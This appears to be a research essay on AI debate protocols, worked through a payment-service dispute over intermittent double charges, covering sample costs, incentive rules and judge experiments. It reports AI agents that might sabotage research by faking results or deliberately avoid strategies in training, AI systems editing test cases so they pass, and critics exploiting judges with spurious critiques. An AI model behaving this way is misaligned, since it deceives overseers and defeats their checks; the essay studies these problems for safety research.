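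The critic in the proof wouldn't even have stopped the debate. It samples each step itself and objects only if its estimate differs from the stated probability by at least 1/(2d), which is 1/300 here.

### When small differences can be ignored

Ignoring such differences is sensible in the caffeine review, because the conclusion hardly depends on whether 75% or 75.1% of people would reject a study. More generally, if K is 1 and every stated probability is within 1/150 of the truth, the probability that the final answer is yes changes by less than 1/150. The plan can easily tolerate that change, since the probability of a "yes" is at least 2/3 when yes is right and at most 1/3 when it is wrong.

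But the payment dispute needs a K of at least 37, rather than 1. The judge wants a plan that answers yes at least 2/3 of the time if the service fails 1 time in 100, and at most 1/3 of the time if it fails 1 time in 1,000. The probability of a yes therefore has to change by at least 1/3 when the failure rate changes by only 0.009. With K at 37, the tolerance shrinks to about 1 in 22,000, which is more than fine enough, but r grows to about 27 billion.

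The 630-run test has an even larger K, up to about 171. Checking a single run of the service with the protocol would take about 580 billion samples, while the judge could carry out the whole test with 630. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that their theorem saves the judge work only if K grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps. With the published constants, even a plan with K = 1 saves work only if it has more than about 20 million steps.

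Using too small a K is dangerous when one failure is ruinous. Suppose the service destroys the shop's records 1 time in 10,000. Over 10,000 orders, the chance of ruin is 63%, but a judge that used the tolerance for K = 1 would accept the proposer's claim that the service never destroys the records. That verdict doesn't follow from the theorem, because the plan "report whether any of 10,000 orders destroys the records" has a K of about 10,000. With that K, the tolerance is 1 in 6 million and r is about 2 quadrillion.

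So the judge can ignore an error in the failure rate if it is still small after multiplying by the number of uses and the harm of each failure. An error of 1 in 600 is too large even for double charges. Across 10,000 orders a year, the estimate could miss almost 17 double charges, and the shop can handle only about ten.

### Estimating a rate and seeing a failure

Much of the cost comes from asking the judge to estimate a probability. The average of n runs typically misses the true probability by √(p(1 − p)/n). To halve that error, the judge needs four times as many runs, so estimating a probability to within e takes on the order of 1/e² runs. Seeing one failure takes on the order of 1/p. With 95% confidence:

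| Precision, or failure rate | Runs to estimate a probability near one half that precisely | Runs to see one failure at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 9,600 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 960,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 96 million | about 30,000 |

The middle column shows the worst case. Results vary less from run to run when failures are rare, so estimating a rate near 1 in 10,000 to within 1 in 10,000 takes only about 38,000 runs. The protocol has to allow enough runs for the worst case because the proposer may state any probability, including three quarters.

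It also penalizes the proposer for both overstating and understating a probability. That is right when later steps depend on the figure, but it would be perverse for the payment service, where a proposer that admitted to a failure rate of 1 in 100 would lose if the service turned out never to fail.

Debaters who don't already know the oracle's probabilities need even more samples than the judge. In the proof, an honest debater samples every step, which takes about 50 billion samples for a plan with 1,000 steps and K = 1. According to the paper, AI debaters can avoid this sampling because they learn to predict human judgements during training, so only the judge has to consult real people. But a debater is less likely to know from training that a new payment service fails 1 time in 10,000.

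### A failing order is a witness

The critic's job is easier if it only has to show that some kind of order fails too often, because it can name that kind of order and the judge can test it alone.

Complexity theorists call such evidence a *witness*: something that lets a checker confirm a "yes" without repeating the search for it. The class *NP* contains the questions for which every "yes" has a witness that a computer can check quickly. The class *MA* (for Merlin and Arthur, the wizard who supplies the evidence and the king who checks it) allows the check to involve chance. For a question in MA:

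- if the answer is yes, at least one witness passes the check with probability above 2/3;
- if the answer is no, every possible witness passes with probability below 1/3.

"Is there an order that this service double-charges at least 1 time in 100?" nearly fits this definition. The witness is the order and the bank's response time. The check is the 630-run test, whose error rates are well within these limits. To fit exactly, the question also needs a promise that no order's failure rate lies between those two figures.

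The claim "No order fails that often" covers every order, and one order passing is no evidence that the others would. If customers could place a million different kinds of order, testing each one 630 times would take about 200 years on one machine, while testing only the critic's order takes less than two hours.

The proposer needs a different kind of evidence, such as proof that the bank always refuses a repeated order number. In their later work on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit their main theorem to questions where the correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that someone can check in a limited time. The claim that no order fails meets this condition only if the proposer has an argument that covers all orders at once.

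The 2023 paper extends the stochastic protocol to MA, with the same 3/5 and 2/5 thresholds. The debater that says "yes" supplies a witness, and the debaters then go through the check step by step. In the payment dispute that debater is the critic, so the usual roles are reversed. The theorem counts an honest debater's work only after it has the witness, so it doesn't guarantee that the critic can find the failing order in a reasonable time. Sometimes a debater can know that a flaw exists but be unable to locate it.

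### One exception among 10,000 orders

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) measures how much harder it is to defend a claim about every case. In its protocol, the proposer divides its claim into smaller ones and says which are true. The critic can object that the conclusion is too *sensitive* to mistakes in the smaller claims, in which case the proposer loses. Otherwise, the critic picks one of them at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that claim. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge checks the remaining claim.

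The sensitivity, ρ, determines how likely the critic is to catch a lie. If the conclusion is false, each randomly picked claim is false with probability at least 1/ρ. In the earlier example of a drug that two thirds of studies support, ρ is 4. If the conclusion is that all 10,000 kinds of order pass, one exception makes it false, so ρ is 10,000.

The critic would then need about 30,000 independent picks for a 95% chance of hitting a single faulty kind of order, the same number as for a failure that appears in 1 run out of 10,000, and for the same reason. If the protocol's limit on ρ is below 10,000, the proposer loses as soon as it makes the claim, even if every order passes.

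A cleverer protocol can't avoid most of this cost. Li and colleagues prove that, to be right with probability 1 − ε, the critic and judge together need at least

(1 − 2ε) · ρ^d

questions to the oracle, where d is now the number of rounds. For 10,000 orders, one round and a 5% error, that is 9,000 questions. The critic can ask nearly all of them, because once it has found the faulty order, the judge only has to check that one. The bound also assumes that the only way to learn about an order is to test it, so an argument from the code could get around it. And it treats each kind of order as either always passing or always failing. If failures are intermittent, each question takes many runs.

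Li and colleagues also discuss a 2026 protocol by Chen, Kalai and Xi that uses only one debater. One version works if the conclusion would still hold with a small share of the oracle's answers wrong. The conclusion "all orders pass" does not meet that condition.

*Debate is efficient with your time* has a more encouraging result: the judge needs to read very little of a disputed computation. One debater writes out every intermediate value, and its opponent points to a wrong one. For a computation of a million simple logical operations, the judge needs to read only about 23 bits: 20 to find the disputed operation and 3 for its two inputs and its output. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and leaves open how many questions the judge must put to human raters. In the payment dispute, a few bits might identify the order to test, but the judge would still have to make the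 630 runs.

### A safety case that tolerates occasional errors

The same distinction between tolerable and ruinous errors appears when researchers try to use debate to show that an AI system is safe to deploy. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection. It then sends back a paper, and the company resets the data centre.

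The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives wrong answers only in a small share of cases.
3. Further training during deployment keeps the error rate below some limit ε.
4. An agent with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

The sketch uses prover-estimator debate instead of the stochastic-oracle protocol, but its fourth claim, like the tolerance of 1 in 600, holds only if a few errors can't do much damage. Buhl and colleagues say debate training "might be sufficient" in such low-stakes settings. In a high-stakes setting, the fourth claim is false by definition. The third claim also fails, because the company can't safely wait for a mistake and then train the agent not to repeat it.

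To support the fourth claim, they would estimate how many bad actions sabotage requires and show that the agent can't take that many. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a session and 1 in 1,000 is bad, so it takes ten bad actions on average. That is too few if sabotage requires 50, but more than enough if it requires only one.

An average doesn't limit the number of bad actions in any one session, though, so they could be concentrated in a few sessions, like double charges during a bank outage. Buhl and colleagues assume that each remaining error could be as harmful as possible, so they can't dismiss this pattern as unlikely. They propose retraining the agent every few steps and resetting the data centre so that sessions can't build on one another. They would also debate the finished paper several times and use it only if every debate came out in its favour. Like repeated runs, repeated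 debates do little about a mistake that the judge makes every time.

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate has a similar gap, because it holds only on average across questions. An honest critic could do well overall and still lose on the few questions that matter most. The guarantee for Li and colleagues' protocol holds for each question separately, but only the proposer of a sufficiently stable argument can use that guarantee to win.

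Buhl and colleagues don't think current techniques can support a strong version of their argument. One large gap is that nobody knows how to rule out an agent that deliberately avoids trying certain strategies in training so that training won't reinforce them. For high-stakes settings, they suggest debating several possible actions before the agent takes any of them. They think this might restore the third claim but would only partly restore the fourth, since a single harmful action that passed the debate could still be ruinous.

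## How the rules change debaters' choices and the judge's bill

A debater trained to win will adapt to whatever the protocol rewards. Besides the test itself, two rules matter: what happens when the evidence runs out, and who pays for collecting it. Nobody seems to have worked out either for intermittent failures, so the figures for the payment service below are new calculations. They set the prize for winning at 1.

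### Three defaults for an undecided test

| Verdict if undecided | A dishonest proposer would | A dishonest critic would |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer wins | make the test slow, or argue about its conditions until the budget runs out | make many false allegations and hope that chance failures prove one |
| Critic wins | tamper with the test so that it passes | allege a failure too rare to test |
| No decision | stall when it expects to lose | make an untestable allegation when it expects to lose |

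Suppose the proposer wins undecided cases and the judge can use one machine for an hour and 45 minutes, enough for 630 ten-second runs. A proposer that knows about the double charge could add start-up steps that make each run last a minute, leaving the judge only 105 runs. If the service fails 1 time in 100, the critic's chance of proving it with the sequential test falls from about 90% to 28%. The judge can prevent this by setting its budget in runs instead of hours, though slow runs would then use more machine time.

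This default can also hide many real faults. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024) cites a study of nine months of test failures in Chromium, where ignoring every failure of a flaky test would have missed 76% of regression faults (faults that a code change introduces).

Elasky and colleagues gave their judges a mild version of the same default. The judges needed a specific input and a trace showing the wrong output to call a program incorrect, and their instructions were to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. That is reasonable for a competitive-programming problem, but a bug that double-charges an order 1 time in 100 charges it correctly the other 99 times, so the proposer could answer any failing trace with a passing one.

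If the critic wins undecided cases, the proposer gains nothing by stalling and has to make the test pass. Li and colleagues note that when a training environment for software engineering is even slightly misconfigured, AI systems often edit test cases so that they always pass, so the judge should keep the test where the proposer can't change it. Cheating is easier for the critic, which only needs to name a failure so rare that the judge can't do enough runs to look for it.

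Under Li and colleagues' protocol, the proposer loses if its argument is too sensitive to mistakes. The critic has to demonstrate this sensitivity from the argument's structure, so it can't invoke the rule merely by asserting that the argument is fragile or that a failure is too rare to test.

If the debaters split the prize when a debate ends without a decision, a critic facing a sound service can make an untestable allegation and get half a win instead of an almost certain loss. A proposer with a faulty service can do the same by stalling. Giving neither debater anything is better. A debater can still deny its opponent a win, but it earns nothing by doing so.

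The shop can still launch the service or hold it back, whichever is safer, without rewarding either debater, so the default for the launch doesn't have to match the default for the reward. This works only if the debaters care about their reward. A critic that wants to block the launch for some other reason could still do so with an untestable allegation.

### An allegation too rare to test

If the critic alleges a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the judge needs about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. That would take one machine about five weeks.

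If the alleged failure is a double charge, the judge doesn't need any runs, because the shop tolerates double charges on 1 in 1,000 orders and could accept the service even if the critic were right. The allegation matters if the failure destroys the shop's records. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a shop with 10,000 orders a year would have a 9.5% chance of ruin each year. But a service with this fault would pass 630 runs 99.4% of the time, and a perfect one would always pass, so the judge would learn almost nothing from a clean result.

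Debate researchers have found a similar problem in arguments. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong, but the honest one could only say that each step had a small chance of being flawed. Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*.

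Barnes and Christiano's simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number that is known not to be prime but that nobody has publicly factored. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but a debater who could always identify a false one could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, because the judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They found the physics arguments harder to dismiss.

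The judge can't solve the problem by always believing the debater who says there is a hidden flaw, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. Every step the judge checks in a sound argument will be correct, but so will almost every step in an obfuscated one. The payment judge is in the same position, because a service that fails 1 time in 100,000 passes almost as many runs as a perfect one.

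Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust a large argument only if random checks could find a flaw in it. The argument must either be small enough to search or be robust enough that only many flaws would make it wrong. The double charge fits the robust case because the shop's decision changes only if there are many failures, but destroyed records don't fit it because one failure is enough to change the decision.

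The similarity ends once somebody finds the flaw. In an obfuscated argument, the critic can point to the bad step and the judge can check it directly. In the payment dispute, the critic may already know exactly which order fails, but the judge could still need 300,000 runs to see it happen.

On the other hand, more computers can solve the payment judge's problem. With 500 machines, 300,000 runs take about 100 minutes, and nobody has to understand them. But an obfuscated argument may have far too many steps to check on any budget, and each step may need human judgement. The critic in the payment case may also be able to record the failure and replay it, or force the events that cause it. Recording one correct step of an obfuscated argument doesn't help anyone find the incorrect one.

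In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the critic give probabilities for the steps so that it doesn't have to find the bad step. That wouldn't help much here, because the dispute is already about a probability and the judge still needs evidence for it.

### Charging for failed allegations

In the training game that Kenton and colleagues used, a critic whose objection fails completely scores zero, the same as one that agrees with a correct solution and convinces the judge, so it loses nothing by objecting. Kenton and colleagues report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, critics learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques, even as the proposers' accuracy rose.

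A charge for failed allegations would give the critic something to lose. Suppose a credited allegation earns 1, a dismissed one costs s, and the judge makes each kind of error 5% of the time. The average results are:

- false allegation: 0.05 · 1 − 0.95 · s = 0.05 − 0.95s
- true allegation: 0.95 · 1 − 0.05 · s = 0.95 − 0.05s

A false allegation loses on average once the charge s exceeds 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. At that charge, a true one still earns about 0.947 on average. Because fresh runs decide the verdict, these averages don't depend on how well the proposer argues.

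The critic may not know whether its allegation is true. If it believes the allegation with probability q, it should file when the average of the two results, weighted by q and 1 − q, is above zero. That happens when

q > (0.95s − 0.05) / (0.9 · (1 + s)).

| Charge | How sure the critic must be before filing |
|---|---|
| 0.053 | barely above 0% |
| 0.25 | 17% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 83% |

A shop that would lose far more from a faulty launch than from a delay should keep the charge low, because it wants critics to raise even allegations that are unlikely to be correct. The charge needed to deter false allegations also depends on the default verdict. If the critic wins undecided cases under the 630-run limit, false credit rises to 9.6%, and the charge must be at least 0.106.

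The closest precedent in debate research is a rule that Barnes and Christiano call *recursion payments*. A debater who wants to choose which part of an argument to examine next must give up a little of its score. If neither debater will do so, the debate ends. Barnes and Christiano meant the rule to stop dishonest debaters from returning to the same question forever, but it also means that a debater loses score for taking up the judge's time.

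Barnes and Christiano also had to handle disputed probabilities. Suppose the honest figure is 98% and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whichever figure fits a single outcome better, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. They therefore reward debaters according to how strongly the evidence favours one probability over the other. For the payment service, the critic's reward would be its running score from the sequential test, so the judge wouldn't have to choose a charge. Over 630 runs, the critic would gain about 8.9 points on average if its figure of 1 in 100 were right and lose about 4.2 if the true rate were 1 in 1,000.

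Like AIxCC's penalty, charges can deter an honest critic from reporting a very rare failure. Suppose the service destroys the shop's records 1 time in 100,000, and the judge will credit any confirmed failure in 630 runs. The critic has a 0.6% chance of winning, so with a charge of 0.053, it loses about 0.046 on average by reporting the failure.

Part of the answer is to match the charge to the test. If a false allegation wins with probability a and a true one with probability w, the charge should be above a/(1 − a) and below w/(1 − w). For the usual 5% errors, any charge between 0.053 and 19 works. For the destroyed records, a service at the tolerable rate of 1 in 100 million would produce a failure in about 6 out of a million tests, so the lower limit is 0.000006. The upper limit is 0.006. A charge of 0.001 deters the false allegation and leaves a small expected gain from the true one.

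The judge could instead waive the charge when a test ends undecided, as it should when 630 clean runs are the only evidence against a claimed failure rate of 1 in 100,000. An honest critic then risks nothing, but a dishonest one can waste the judge's runs without being charged, so the protocol needs to limit how many such allegations it will test.

A critic with a recording has a much better chance of winning than 0.6% if the replay works and the judge can force the same events in a live test, and an ordinary charge is then unlikely to deter it. A critic without a recording could still file a warning that carries neither a prize nor a charge. The shop might respond by backing up its records before each repeated request, which is cheaper than finding out whether the warning is true.

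### Who pays for the runs

Suppose a test machine costs 36 cents an hour, so a ten-second run costs a tenth of a cent. The 630-run test then costs $0.63, roughly ten times the cost of a full debate on a programming problem between the larger Qwen models used by Elasky and colleagues, which they estimate at about $0.06. A test of 300,000 runs costs $300.

The next table covers an alleged failure rate of 1 in 100,000 runs. The judge stops at the first failure or after 300,000 runs. When the allegation is false, the service never fails.

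| Who pays | Average cost to an honest critic | Cost to a critic with a false allegation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | $95 | $300 | Critics with little money stay silent |
| Proposer | $0 | $0 | Critics can run up the bill |
| Judge | $0 | $0 | Neither debater has a reason to save runs |
| Loser | $15 | $300 | Undecided tests need a separate rule |

Making the critic pay for testing discourages false allegations, but it also lets the proposer protect itself by writing software that is expensive to test. If the proposer pays, it will write software that is quick to test, but the critic could overwhelm it with allegations. If the judge pays, both debaters can make their case, but either could abuse the judge's budget.

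Loser-pays is the most promising of the four rules. The loser's bill grows with the length of the test, so a debater who already knows it is wrong can save money by conceding before the runs begin. A stalling proposer also risks paying for the slow runs it caused. The judge should pay in advance, so that a critic with no money can still file, and then recover the cost from the loser. If a test is undecided, the judge can cover the cost up to a fixed limit.

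In training, the payments would be points deducted from a model's reward. Kenton and colleagues already deduct points from a critic that exceeds its word limit, in proportion to the excess. The same method could apply to runs.

None of these arrangements reimburses the critic for its search. Finding a failure that occurs 1 time in 100,000 takes 100,000 runs on average, which cost $100. If the critic then has a 0.6% chance of proving the failure, the prize must be worth about $16,000 for the critic to break even on average.

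### What judges do with a critic's claim

These incentives depend on the judge following the evidence. Elasky and colleagues tested whether AI judges follow it, using five pairs of models. Three pairs worked on programming problems from CodeContests+, and two on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule for transforming coloured grids. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for its own answer and no critic replies.

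They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. If 60.8% of answers were right, a judge that approved every answer would have an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378. The last two columns of the table show how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from debate | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
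|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

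Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge more often treated its objection as testimony to summarise. With only five pairs, it is hard to say which condition matters more. The first result also depends on the judge's instructions and fell to +7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

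The figures for checking are less certain than those for accuracy. Another AI model, Claude Opus, rated whether judges had checked in a sample of transcripts, and no human verified its ratings. The judges also couldn't run anything, so "checking" meant reasoning through the code or puzzle.

A later update gives reason to doubt that judges checked as well as the table suggests. A judge can write out a plausible trace and still be following the critic. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the stronger Qwen judge's recall (the share of cases it caught) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of this gap may arise because critics make mistakes on harder problems. Even so, the paper concludes that the judges were "likely just rubber stamping", despite instructions to check for themselves.

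The update also adds mathematics, and debate now helps in five of eight combinations of models and subject. But a commenter objected that the setup wasn't adversarial debate, since the critic was free to agree with the proposer, and Elasky and colleagues agreed. Their results therefore provide little evidence about a critic that gains by inventing a fault.

Telling a judge to demand better evidence doesn't reliably help either. When Elasky and colleagues removed the instructions about skepticism and standards of proof, the Qwen3.5-35B judge improved by about 8 points in consultancy, while gpt-oss-20B got worse in every format. In one case under the original instructions, a judge overruled two debaters who had both correctly approved a program, citing a nonexistent bug that the line directly above the supposed error prevented.

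When a failure is intermittent, even an honest trace provides only about as much evidence as one run, because it follows one order of events. A judge that traces the payment code assuming the bank responds quickly will find one charge and may conclude that the critic is wrong.

The experiments suggest that leaving out the later speeches could save money. On the three pairs that benefited, the judge reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time when it saw only the proposer's answer and the critic's opening statement. For the larger Qwen models, this cut the estimated cost from about $0.06 to $0.02. The payment judge may also do better to spend its budget on runs than on further rounds of argument.

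### No debate experiment on intermittent failures

A search of preprints up to October 2026 found no debate experiment in which the disputed failure was intermittent. The existing experiments on code are mostly designed to exclude such failures.

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions on programming tasks and puzzles. In one programming setup where two debaters each offered a solution, judges approved 90% of incorrect answers after a debate, 39% after consultancy, and 30% with no arguments. The explanation at the time was that judges too readily believe one of two confident debaters.

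In a later paper, Elasky and colleagues instead blame faulty tests and ambiguous instructions in BigCodeBench, the collection of tasks they had used. If a test was wrong, a critic could still truthfully say that a program would fail it. In their review of all 1,140 tasks, an AI evaluator flagged problems in 57%. The benchmark's maintainers list flaky tests among its known faults. Cleaning up these tasks makes sense for measuring a judge's accuracy, but it also leaves the judge with no practice on unreliable evidence.

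Other benchmarks contain suitable material. According to *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs for AI systems to fix, have test suites that give inconsistent results on the same solution. In two problems, some AI-written solutions had real intermittent faults. They didn't put the items of an unordered set into a fixed order, so they passed only on "lucky" runs.

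*DebateCoder* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to settling disputes with runs. Two models write test cases to break each other's programs, and a computer runs the tests without a judge. Each model uses the results to improve its own program. The process stops when both programs pass a set of public tests, when their results keep getting worse, or after ten rounds. GPT-4o-mini solved 45% of the introductory problems in one benchmark this way, up from 29% on its first attempt, though the paper reports the best of at least three repetitions for each method. A program that fails 1 time in 100 would usually pass a single run of any test, and nothing would prompt the models to test it again.

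*AgentAssay* (2026) treats varying results as a normal feature of AI agents and adapts Wald's sequential test to check whether an agent has got worse. But nobody in its setup argues for or against the agent.

An experiment could combine these approaches by planting faults with known failure rates in working programs, mixing in sound programs, and limiting the number of runs the judge gets. Varying the default verdict and the charge would show whether critics file fewer false allegations and whether they stop reporting rare but serious faults.

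### A complete ruling on the double charge

This example shows how the payment dispute could end under the rules that seem to work best, using an invented result but real calculations.

1. **Filing.** The critic alleges that the current version of the service charges at least 1 order in 100 twice. It supplies a test order, and a failure means two completed charges in the dummy bank's records. The judge sets the tolerable rate at 1 in 1,000, the target for each error at 5%, the maximum at 1,000 runs and the charge for a failed allegation at 0.1. If the test is undecided, neither debater earns or pays anything, and the service stays off.

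2. **Replay.** The critic's recording shows the service waiting six seconds and then repeating the request under a new order number. The judge replays it once and sees the same thing. It then delays a live dummy bank by six seconds and gets two charges, which proves that a double charge can happen. Neither of these runs counts towards the failure rate.

3. **Checks on the test.** The judge deliberately charges one order twice, and the test reports a failure, as it should. The shop's records show that the bank takes at least six seconds on 1 order in 50. For the fresh runs, the dummy bank draws its response times from those records. The proposer accepts these conditions before the runs begin.

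4. **Fresh runs.** The judge starts every run on a clean machine and alternates the service with a control program that sends each request only once. The service fails on runs 212, 347 and 431. The second failure comes too late to decide the case, but the third comes before the limit of 440. The judge stops there. The results are about 21 times as probable at 1 in 100 as at 1 in 1,000.

5. **Cause.** The control program has no failures in 431 runs. Three against none could still be chance, so the judge inspects the three failed runs. Each shows a slow answer followed by a second request with a new order number, as in the recording.

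6. **Verdict.** The judge credits the critic, and the shop keeps the service off. The observed rate is 1 in 144, but the ruling doesn't claim that this is the true rate. A 95% confidence sequence still runs from about 1 in 4,700 to 1 in 28, so the report gives the counts as well as the verdict.

7. **Cost.** The judge made 865 runs: 431 of the service, 431 of the control program and three preliminary ones. They took about two hours and 24 minutes on one machine and cost $0.87, which the proposer repays. The critic receives the prize and pays no charge.

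If the third failure had not come by run 837, the judge would have dismissed the allegation, and the critic would have paid the charge and the cost of the runs. If the test had reached 1,000 runs without a decision, the judge would have paid about $2 for the service and control runs together.

The proposer can now change the service so that a repeated request keeps its original order number. If the proposer can't also show that the real bank refuses duplicates, it needs 2,995 clean runs of the new version, which would cost about $3.
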